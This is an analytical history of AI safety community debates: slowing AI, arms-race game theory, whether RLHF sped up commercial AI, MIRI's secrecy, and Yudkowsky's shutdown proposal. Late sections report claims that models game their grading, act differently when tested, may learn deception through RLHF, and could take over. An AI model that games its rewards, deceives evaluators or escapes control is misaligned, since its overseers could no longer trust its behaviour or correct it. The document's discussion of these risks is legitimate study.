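Commenters on LessWrong gave less comforting examples. One pointed out that governments had held back nuclear power while building thousands of nuclear warheads, and feared that the world would likewise lose AI's benefits and keep its military uses. Others noted that several more countries had acquired nuclear weapons after the treaty meant to prevent it. The world has survived that, but it might not survive a few countries or companies evading a ban on superintelligence. Some raised gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments were still funding it after a pandemic, although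 it had few powerful defenders and its danger is easy to explain, so these commenters saw little reason to expect governments to stop AI.

Someone replied that the American government had already put costly restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China, and had done nothing comparable about virus research. The restrictions show that officials took AI seriously, but they were meant to hold back a rival, and it is easier to persuade a government to do that than to hold back its own companies. Grace's history disproves the claim that profit makes a technology inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that governments expect to determine which country is strongest.

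### When it makes sense to race

Grace's most technical argument concerned the "arms race". She began with two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes all the other's possessions, worth 10. The lone builder gains 9 and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Each player does better by building, whether the other builds (−1 rather than −10) or not (9 rather than 0). People usually have this situation in mind when they say that a careful country or company cannot risk stopping.

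She then added a chance, *p*, of doom if either player builds. Doom makes both players lose 10. Building takes 1 off a player's payoff. A lone builder also gains 10 if the world survives and loses 10 if it does not, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. A player who does not build while the other does loses 10 whether or not the world survives. Grace worked through the case of a 50% chance of doom; the other columns follow from the same rules.

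| Expected payoff to a player who… | 20% chance of doom | 50% chance of doom | 95% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes, and the other passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| builds, and the other passes | 5 | −1 | −10 |
| builds, and the other builds | −3 | −6 | −10.5 |
| passes, and the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With a 20% chance of doom, the players are still in an arms race, and each should build whatever the other does. At 50%, each should copy the other, because passing is better if the rival passes (a payoff of 0 rather than −1) and building is better if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10). At 95%, neither should build, even if the other does. The best strategy changes at 45% and 90%.

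Between those boundaries, the right choice depends on how much the players trust each other. At a 50% chance of doom, a player should build if they think the rival is more than 20% likely to build. That threshold rises to 50% at a 60% chance of doom, and to about 88% at an 80% chance. So two players who would both prefer peace can still end up racing, with each expecting to lose 6 units, because neither is sure the other won't build. This supports Grace's advice to talk to the supposed opponent.

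Grace stressed that the numbers were invented, and they rest on two large, unstated assumptions. One is that losing to a rival is as bad as extinction. Friends of hers defended a similar view, arguing that the other side might lock in foolish values forever, so even a small chance of winning was worth a great deal. Grace doubted that foreigners who controlled a superintelligence would create a much worse future than Americans would. If losing to a rival in a surviving world reduced a player's payoff by less than 2 units, a player facing a 50% chance of doom should choose not to build, even when the rival builds.

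The other assumption is that a second builder does not add to the danger. In practice, racing leaves less time for safety, so Grace built a more elaborate model in a spreadsheet. Its players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example she gave unaligned AI only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival put everything into capabilities and was more likely to misuse a victory. In the model, the responsible player does best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning, though most people would say it must race. Half the benefit of its safety work goes to the rival, which then wins with a safer AI. Grace called these models flawed, and claimed only that the answer changes with plausible changes in the numbers.

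Several commenters argued that developers face a series of choices about whether to make an AI slightly better than the last one, rather than a single choice about whether to build a superintelligence. Each step usually brings profit and does no great harm, but developers do not know how many they can take before one is fatal. As one commenter put it, the players begin in an arms race and enter a suicide race at a point that each estimates differently. If there are enough players, the most optimistic will cross that point. Another complained that Grace had ignored the closest precedent, since scientists in the Second World War kept building the atomic bomb after considering whether it might ignite the atmosphere. These objections do not refute her calculation, but they make it hard to apply, because *p* changes as AI improves and the players disagree about its value.

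### Allies, foreigners and the public

Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected any attempt to regulate AGI research to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Others called such attempts "defection", a term from game theory for betraying a partner. Grace objected to the word. She argued that asking AI researchers for caution was cooperating with them, because they do not want to destroy the world and the median researcher in a survey had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. She also could not see what the labs were giving up in a partnership where the safety side kept quiet and the labs kept building. She wrote that people who feared retaliation should say "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect".

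She also asked who "we" were. If pressuring the labs would be a betrayal only for their friends in AI safety, then people outside that circle could do it. If America would slow down were it not for China, then China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and someone could tell the Chinese so. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans would. Her evidence that ordinary people could understand the danger of advanced AI was also informal. It came from people such as Uber drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist who had talked about it at length.

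Andrew Critch agreed with her, based on his own conversations with strangers. A more sceptical commenter replied that the public worried less about AI than about climate change or nuclear war, and that officials listened to experts, most of whom expected AI to do more good than harm. For example, the commenter said, President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI, and concluded that the threat was not immediate. The commenter thought safety people should first produce evidence that convinced scientists, and a slowdown might follow. In reply to worries about clumsy regulation, Grace said she thought officials did not need to understand AI to slow it, because ill-informed rules slow things down all the time.

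She guessed that persuading the ten most important lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this. A later commenter replied that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had clearly thought about pausing and decided against it, and that a dozen companies behind them would also need persuading.

Opposition did not completely end the alliance, despite the warning that it would. The labs kept employing safety researchers after MIRI and others began campaigning for a halt in 2023. The campaigns may still have done harm, since nobody knows how many researchers they alienated or what the labs might otherwise have agreed to in private.

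### Whether delay would help

Some doubted that people should slow AI even if they could. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave his reasons on LessWrong, and a reader repeated them under the EA Forum copy of *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. Shah expected a delay to create an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms that would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. He also gave a more specific version of Alexander's worry about careful companies. A public campaign might win limits on companies that said they were building AGI, but not on those that denied it while building much the same thing. He also preferred to use his limited resources for alignment.

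Grace had discussed arguments of the first kind and thought they could go either way. She was more confident that time was useful. A delay of one year would give the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part had to go towards the problem. Public opinion could also change quickly, as it had in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread, so a one-year delay might lead to a longer one.

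Another commenter wanted to prepare now for a slowdown later, because they thought a year with advanced systems might be ten times as useful to safety researchers as a year with the systems of 2022, and governments would be readier to act after an alarming demonstration. The plan's obvious weakness is that someone has to recognise the right moment and still be able to stop. The commenter mentioned a different weakness, that some research takes time however good the systems are, because people must discard bad theories before they can find better ones.

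In December 2022, MIRI's Rob Bensinger published *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, written from Nate Soares's notes. Soares distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from "serial" research, in which each step depends on the one before, so adding staff does little to speed it up. He thought alignment was short of serial research, while advances in capabilities mostly helped the parallel kind. Researchers already had plenty of AI systems they did not understand, he argued, so they did not need stronger ones before looking for a better approach. Ideally, he said, the whole world would pause work that brought AGI nearer, though not permanently, because he thought a future without AGI would lose nearly all its value.

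Soares did not think such a worldwide break was achievable. But he thought any researcher or company could do some good by stopping alone, or at least by not publishing, since each contribution they held back gave humanity slightly more time. Alexander had feared that if OpenAI stopped, someone more careless would take the lead. That mattered much less to Soares, who expected everyone to die if OpenAI succeeded on its current path. In terms of Grace's game, he put the chance of doom near the top of the scale, where a player has no reason to build AI just because a rival is building it.

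### MIRI's judgement of the labs

Bensinger and Soares also thought OpenAI's effect on the world was "robustly negative", because its capabilities work outweighed everything else it did. They said the same of DeepMind and of the AI groups at Google and Facebook, and they named Anthropic among the labs that should stop. Soares shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of OpenAI's original plan but was somewhat less pessimistic about the company as it was in 2022.

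Most of the post is nevertheless polite. Yudkowsky had prompted it by asking MIRI to praise OpenAI for publishing its plan for aligning AI. Soares liked OpenAI's charter and its willingness to talk to critics. He ranked it about level with DeepMind and perhaps slightly behind Anthropic in how seriously it took the danger. But he and Bensinger did not want such praise to encourage anyone to stay in the business or join it. They thought these merits did not come close to making up for "adding another capabilities org to the world". This directly answered the common defence that the safety-minded labs were better than their competitors.

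One reader objected that OpenAI received an unfair share of the criticism when it was doing more for safety than nearly anyone else. Another replied that OpenAI deserved closer attention because it was at the forefront of research and gained goodwill from its friendships in the community. This commenter also said that OpenAI made employees sign non-disparagement agreements, so former alignment staff could not explain why they had left.

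In the most developed reply on LessWrong, a commenter considered what would happen if worried researchers took MIRI's advice. If 20% of capabilities researchers were very concerned about alignment and all of them left, the commenter guessed that progress would slow by only 5–10%, because each additional researcher contributes less than the last and faster computers drive much of the progress. The remaining researchers would be the ones who did not worry, and they would have no sympathetic colleagues to warn them when AI became dangerous. The commenter also thought that people learned how AI works by trying to improve it, and that a single doctoral student had almost no effect on timelines.

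Others answered that people could learn without advancing the state of the art, and could keep quiet about anything important they discovered. It was also a mistake to treat one student's effect as zero, because one student's alignment research would then count for nothing too. The forecast about who would be left behind is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that worried employees would speak up and that managers would listen when it mattered.

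### Fear, friendship and the hope of living for ever

The arguments about China, careless rivals and overhangs are strategic reasons for not opposing the labs. They should persuade anyone who shares the relevant beliefs about AI, whoever their friends are, and so should Soares's case on the other side. Grace thought people also had motives that depended on their own position. She had encountered some of these motives in months of conversation and inferred others, so her list is informed guesswork about a community she belonged to.

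Some people hoped that a safe superintelligence would arrive in time to save their own generation from death. Even if a delay did no harm to later generations, they might die just before a utopia. Grace suggested that narrower AI might do a good deal for medicine in the meantime. Others greatly respected technology and hated to find themselves on the side of the Luddites, or felt that working out how to create a mind was too interesting to give up. Many disliked conflict, and obstructing someone else's project seemed to need a stronger justification than pursuing one's own. Grace agreed with another LessWrong writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

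Commenters disagreed about the taboo. Critch wrote that it had felt "fraught to even suggest" on LessWrong that outsiders might recognise the danger and be worth working with. One critic called this unfair, because the whole field of AI governance rested on that idea. Another said that people had proposed coordination all the time, and that even Yudkowsky had apparently long wanted to protect DeepMind's monopoly on AGI development. These replies show that the community discussed cooperating with outsiders, but not that it discussed opposing the labs, which Grace had found missing. Another commenter warned that in some jobs a person could lose a promotion, or the job itself, just for associating with people who wanted to suppress AI research.

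The alliance with the labs is the hardest reason to classify, because access to models and influence over researchers had strategic value, but the people who weighed that value often worked at the labs or had friends there. Grace's question about "we" helps separate strategy from these personal ties. Someone who kept quiet only to protect the alliance would still have had reason to look for outsiders to apply the pressure. If few people did so, as she reports, strategy cannot be the whole explanation.

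Her essay changed some minds. One reader commented on the EA Forum copy that he had found Alexander's arguments very convincing until he read hers, though his own friends and family thought he was crazy when he explained AI risk. Another accepted most of her points but still mildly opposed a slowdown. A later reviewer on LessWrong, who had hesitated over an early draft, thought the essay had probably been very influential and recalled that many people, including the reviewer, took up slowing AI as a goal around the time it came out. The reviewer still thought most of the arguments were good, but also thought that some of the new converts relied too much on rhetoric and forgot how strong the presumption against stopping any technology should be.

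## The 2023 dispute over whether safety work itself sped up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Its success was awkward for people in AI safety because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers worried about AI risk had done much to develop. If RLHF was what made ChatGPT usable, then safety research had helped to start a commercial race.

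### How RLHF turns a text predictor into an assistant

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. When someone types a question, it may continue with more questions. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in early 2022, shows how developers change this:

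1. People called labellers write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This step is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request (between four and nine for InstructGPT), and the labellers rank them.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.
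4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. But the language model is learning to get high scores, and a high score indicates a good answer only while labellers can tell good answers from bad ones.

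Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had defended OpenAI against Ben Hoffman, first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it on people's judgements of its actions. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well only until nobody could stop it. But most researchers he talked to took no interest in these deeper problems, because they thought training on costly human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start working on the deeper problems.

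Christiano considered using simulated feedback for the first project, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. An early attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first language model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind and ran the team until early 2021. By then some of its members were turning the method into a product.

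Before ChatGPT came out, people were already arguing about whether RLHF was alignment research at all. One reader replied to Jacob Hilton's 2022 defence of OpenAI that RLHF was basically capabilities work and made alignment harder by selecting for deception. In another LessWrong exchange, a critic told Christiano that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 but no more aligned, since nobody knew what either model was trying to do. Christiano answered that InstructGPT was mostly trying to do what the user wanted, to the extent it was trying to do anything.

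### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (25 January 2023), Christiano explained why he still stood behind that research. He thought researchers could make little progress on difficult alignment problems until they had put the basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, used the same components as RLHF. He also thought building things taught researchers which ideas were workable. He complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated when some were not much more complex than RLHF.

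Christiano had several answers to the charge that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making it more profitable. He thought RLHF did not yet matter much to profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would certainly have developed it as it became more important. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress to be small, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

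He also argued that without RLHF there would be an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He preferred a world in which training a transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion, since companies that already spend heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he valued extra time at that stage more than extra time earlier.

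Christiano accepted that the case against RLHF would be powerful if training on human judgements could never lead to a safe AI, because most of the benefits would then be imaginary. But he disagreed that the approach could never work. He wrote that almost all the predicted difficulties would arise only after AI passed human level, and that it was unclear how far after. He also thought nobody yet knew whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, and that the existing arguments on this narrower question could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

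In a footnote he added much later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

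### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" to hear this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the long gap between the two releases showed the step was not inevitable. He put the gap at a year and a half, though it was closer to two and a half years. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that, if so, people more interested in capabilities would already be working on it.

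Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's impact. OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for the public to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought more people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted an example of an RLHF team that Christiano had not influenced, and he did not count Anthropic, where many of the same people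 worked. DeepMind does not meet that test either, because Irving led its RLHF work on the chatbot Sparrow. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman gave safety reasons for WebGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor. The most likely replacements for Christiano therefore seem to have been other safety-minded researchers, whom the community might have influenced.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, that about half of this might vary from year to year, and that half of the variation might depend on which products succeeded. That left $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of it for his estimate to hold. One commenter thought the totals were too high, because a large technology company that invested $50 billion in a year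 would have to hire about 55,000 people.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He complained that if Habryka assessed every important event this way, including Microsoft's investment and the founding of OpenAI, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment. Another participant pointed out that counterfactual effects can validly add up to more than the total. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company alone, the company's entire existence is a counterfactual effect of each founder.

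Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive 1–4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to hasten AGI as other AI investment, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than that.

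Those figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact, or four weeks or more, to RLHF, while Christiano put the effect of all his work over four years at a few days. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much RLHF had contributed. Habryka was more worried that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing labs, would now race each other and make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might also make the public want regulation.

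In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano conceded that most of the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF had not worked well on models of GPT-3's generation. He said he had misjudged the size of model they needed by a factor of about a hundred, so he could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. This weakens his main argument that early RLHF let researchers start sooner on the next step. He also thought the stronger case against the safety community was that its members had helped to train large language models. Amodei and Chris Olah have since confirmed in a recorded conversation that OpenAI's safety team did the work on scaling up models, partly because they thought forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously.

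### The evidence from InstructGPT and Sydney

Christiano's claim that supervised training would have done nearly as well as RLHF was the easiest part of the dispute to test. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 without full RLHF and the later text-davinci-003 with it. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a "real but modest" improvement. One participant had found text-davinci-002 poor at dialogue and ChatGPT much better. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, which had come out only days before ChatGPT.

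These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLHF, since the models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI had also trained the older model to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the realistic alternative to RLHF still used a lot of human feedback. Some participants counted this training as a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

Ngo cites the best-known InstructGPT result against Christiano. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. When OpenAI first gave GPT-3 some examples of good answers, labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

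Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, thought the result for the small model was probably "overfit", meaning the model had adapted too closely to its training conditions. OpenAI had trained it to please labellers and then asked labellers to judge it. Ngo found this plausible but did not think it changed much.

A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's comparison does not show how much RLHF itself improved the model, which was what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about. Ngo describes the larger model as one that had already had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's researchers wrote that the two kinds of model differed only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data. InstructGPT's training included both the supervised step and RLHF. The headline result therefore shows only that the two steps together were worth more to these labellers than a hundredfold increase in size.

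Habryka found new evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became hostile towards its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that, if so, supervised training on conversations had produced an "economically unviable" product. He offered to bet that Sydney would keep making much worse errors than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it without RLHF. Someone replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka found this quite plausible but remained sceptical.

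One participant suggested that RLHF made good answers only slightly better but did much more to prevent bad ones, which mattered most to companies deciding whether to release a product. Scott Alexander's account of ChatGPT's launch, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, fits this. He wrote that journalists try to make each new chatbot say something racist, and that RLHF was OpenAI's main strategy for preventing it. Christiano may have been right that a chatbot without RLHF would have impressed people nearly as much, and Habryka may have been right that a large company would have hesitated to release it. The evidence suggests that RLHF was worth more commercially than Christiano allowed, but it gives much less indication of how soon someone else would have used it.

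### The closing of the Lightcone offices

In March 2023 Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace announced that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, was closing its offices for people working on AI risk. Their explanation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, covered much more than RLHF. They wrote that alignment ideas and the EA and rationalist communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They were uncertain, but would have felt better about a world without any of these companies. They thought the community had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

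They did not say how large the effect was, so LessWrong readers tried to estimate it. One had gathered from an earlier conversation that Habryka might mean more than a decade, but thought 6 to 48 months more likely. This reader argued that companies explicitly aiming at AGI had made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models. That brought the start of serious AGI work forward, perhaps by ten years, but had much less effect on when AGI would arrive. Without these companies, video games and other industries would still have driven improvements in computer chips. Somebody would eventually have noticed what the chips could do, and progress would then have been very fast. The reader expected that AGI would have come less than 48 months later, and that its builders would probably have cared even less about safety.

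Someone replied to this reader that an average speedup of a decade "seems quite extreme", and gave only about a 3% chance that the community's deliberate actions had sped AI up by more than ten years. Another reader, who was "very angry about what happened", estimated five years. A commenter who had helped revive LessWrong was surprised that the figures were so low, because they had thought people meant 10 to 40 years. This commenter would not give up LessWrong's whole history, which included explaining the alignment problem, to undo a five-year speedup. They recalled that before the revival it had been hard even to consider that OpenAI might be bad for the world.

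None of these figures came from a model that anyone could check, and they depend heavily on whether similar labs would have appeared anyway. One commenter listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. The estimates for ChatGPT were in weeks, while those for the whole community were mostly in years because they also counted its role in the founding of the labs. Even if Christiano was right about RLHF, he had addressed only a small part of the charge that the community sped up AI.

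The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, accepted Habryka and Pace's account of the community's influence but considered it an achievement. "Kudos to them!" he wrote. He argued that interest in funding AI safety can't be separated from AI progress, because without progress nobody would be seriously interested in safety. He called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He predicted that their warnings would put AI under the influence of national security officials, and doubted that the Doomsters would like the result. He offered no evidence of his own about timelines.

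### MIRI's secrecy and the fear of helping

MIRI had tried to avoid this problem in 2018 by making most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's researchers were often reluctant to discuss their ideas even privately with other alignment researchers.

An insider later explained that Soares and Yudkowsky were thought to have a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities. The worry was that if MIRI's researchers talked freely, this way of thinking might spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. The insider concluded that MIRI had been "overly cautious" on too little evidence and should have shared more.

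Ngo praises MIRI's secrecy policy because MIRI gave up prestige, which the large labs were unwilling to do. But the secrecy also forced people to rely on trust. One LessWrong commenter had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme without the most basic information about it, trusting a colleague who in turn trusted Yudkowsky. Since MIRI's main programme had largely failed by 2020, the secrecy probably held back few discoveries that would have helped the labs, though outsiders cannot check this.

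By late 2023 some people thought this kind of caution had gone too far. The LessWrong post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* complained that the alignment community was becoming paralysed. Its author objected to individuals avoiding AI jobs, abandoning promising research or keeping their results to themselves, but not to government limits on AI or an agreement between labs to pause.

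The author argued that such people slowed AI very little and gave up a lot to do so. If everyone who worried about AI left the field, the labs would hire fewer alignment researchers, and those who remained would have less access to the best models. Governments would also be less likely to act, because they listened to prominent AI researchers. The author pointed to the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, whose organisers listed famous AI scientists first among the signatories, rather than Yudkowsky. The author also suspected a psychological bias, in which people fear making things worse more than they value making them better.

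In the longest reply, a researcher agreed that these downsides were real but thought people should judge each case separately. The researcher would keep quiet about an idea that every builder of AGI will eventually need, because somebody else will publish it sooner or later, and alignment researchers can then discuss it freely. This advice is sensible if the delay is worthwhile, but it assumes that nobody needs the idea for safety work in the meantime. The researcher found such decisions "super annoying and stressful" and never knew whether they were right.

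The writer who made the complaint wanted people to stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk. The researcher answered that some actions speed AI up a great deal for a tiny benefit to safety, and that people who refuse to consider timelines will never notice them. This seems right, but RLHF shows how hard it can be to judge whether an action speeds AI up too much. Christiano had thought carefully about its effects in advance, and people who knew the subject well still could not agree afterwards whether it had sped AI up by days or months.

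### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano returned to the weakness of training on scores at the Hinton Lectures, which Geoffrey Hinton hosted in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

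He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). This also makes testing less reliable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that AI systems can realise they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

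Christiano was not recanting, because he had expected basic RLHF to have this flaw before he helped to build it. In 2023 he wrote that models trained with it would probably try to produce whatever people rated highly. But his advice about speed had changed. In 2023 he argued that slower progress would mostly lead to faster progress later. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wanted the labs to stop their work on better algorithms "right now". The two positions are compatible if a pause is worth much more once AI is nearly dangerous, as he had always believed. In that case, though, the earlier years of faster progress help only if the labs do stop in time.

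They also pay off only if researchers find something better than RLHF. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for models that game their scores will help for the next few generations of AI. Beyond that, Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hoped AI systems would work out the solution themselves.

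## MIRI's turn to campaigning for a halt, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023 MIRI mostly left politics to others. Yudkowsky had told Horgan that he doubted any law could hold AI back for long, and in September 2021 he still saw little point in a delay. Eighteen months later, in a mass-market magazine, he called for a worldwide shutdown, and in 2024 MIRI made that its official aim. Its stated reasons were that alignment research had almost no chance of finishing in time and that people outside the field were easier to persuade than it had expected. MIRI did not argue that helping to start the race gave it a special duty to seek a halt.

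### Yudkowsky's reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, among them Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than none, but that they understated the danger and asked for too little.

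Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like those of 2023, everyone on Earth would die. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years. A six-month pause would provide about a sixtieth of that time.

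His opinion of the public had improved since 2021, when he worried that frightening people would cost goodwill and push governments into a race. Friends now told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. He thought this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry. He wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. He wanted the rest of humanity to solve that problem for them.

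Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Governments and militaries would get no exemptions. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on biology, but he was willing to drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

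### What the TIME article said about force

In the most disputed passage, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that those with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Some readers took this as a call for violence, and others said that he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered in notes dated 30 and 31 March. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that he had stated openly what his proposal would require so that opponents could argue that it was too much. He distinguished lawful force from unlawful force, which he did not endorse. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.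 The nuclear risk he had meant was that the data centre's owner might retaliate after a conventional strike. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions in advance because he thought unclear threats had helped to start both world wars.

He conceded that an alliance that threatened outsiders would be extraordinary, because most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

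The notes did not settle the matter within effective altruism. Under the EA Forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader objected that a very prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The reader thought it was time to take seriously the movement's warnings against "naive utilitarianism", which means doing extreme things because a rough calculation favours them. Yudkowsky had given much the same warning in his 2022 "death with dignity" post. He can answer the charge of hypocrisy by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force, since he was addressing governments, but that distinction does not show that the strikes would make anyone safer.

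Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create alternatives to this last resort. His account is accurate for most of that time, but it leaves out that he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel in 2010.

### Whether 2023 was too early to stop

Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, thought a six-month pause in 2023 would use up political will too soon. He reasoned that companies and governments would tolerate only so much delay, and that six months would be much more valuable when AI was close to automating AI research. One of Grace's readers had also wanted to save a slowdown for later, and Christiano valued extra time late in AI development more than extra time early on.

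Yudkowsky had argued in TIME against waiting, because nobody can calculate in advance when AI will become dangerous and a lab might cross that threshold without noticing. Shulman's argument also assumes that using political will depletes it. No major lab paused in 2023, yet support for slowing AI had grown by 2026, so asking for a pause evidently did not exhaust political will. An actual pause with no visible benefit might have, but this is untested.

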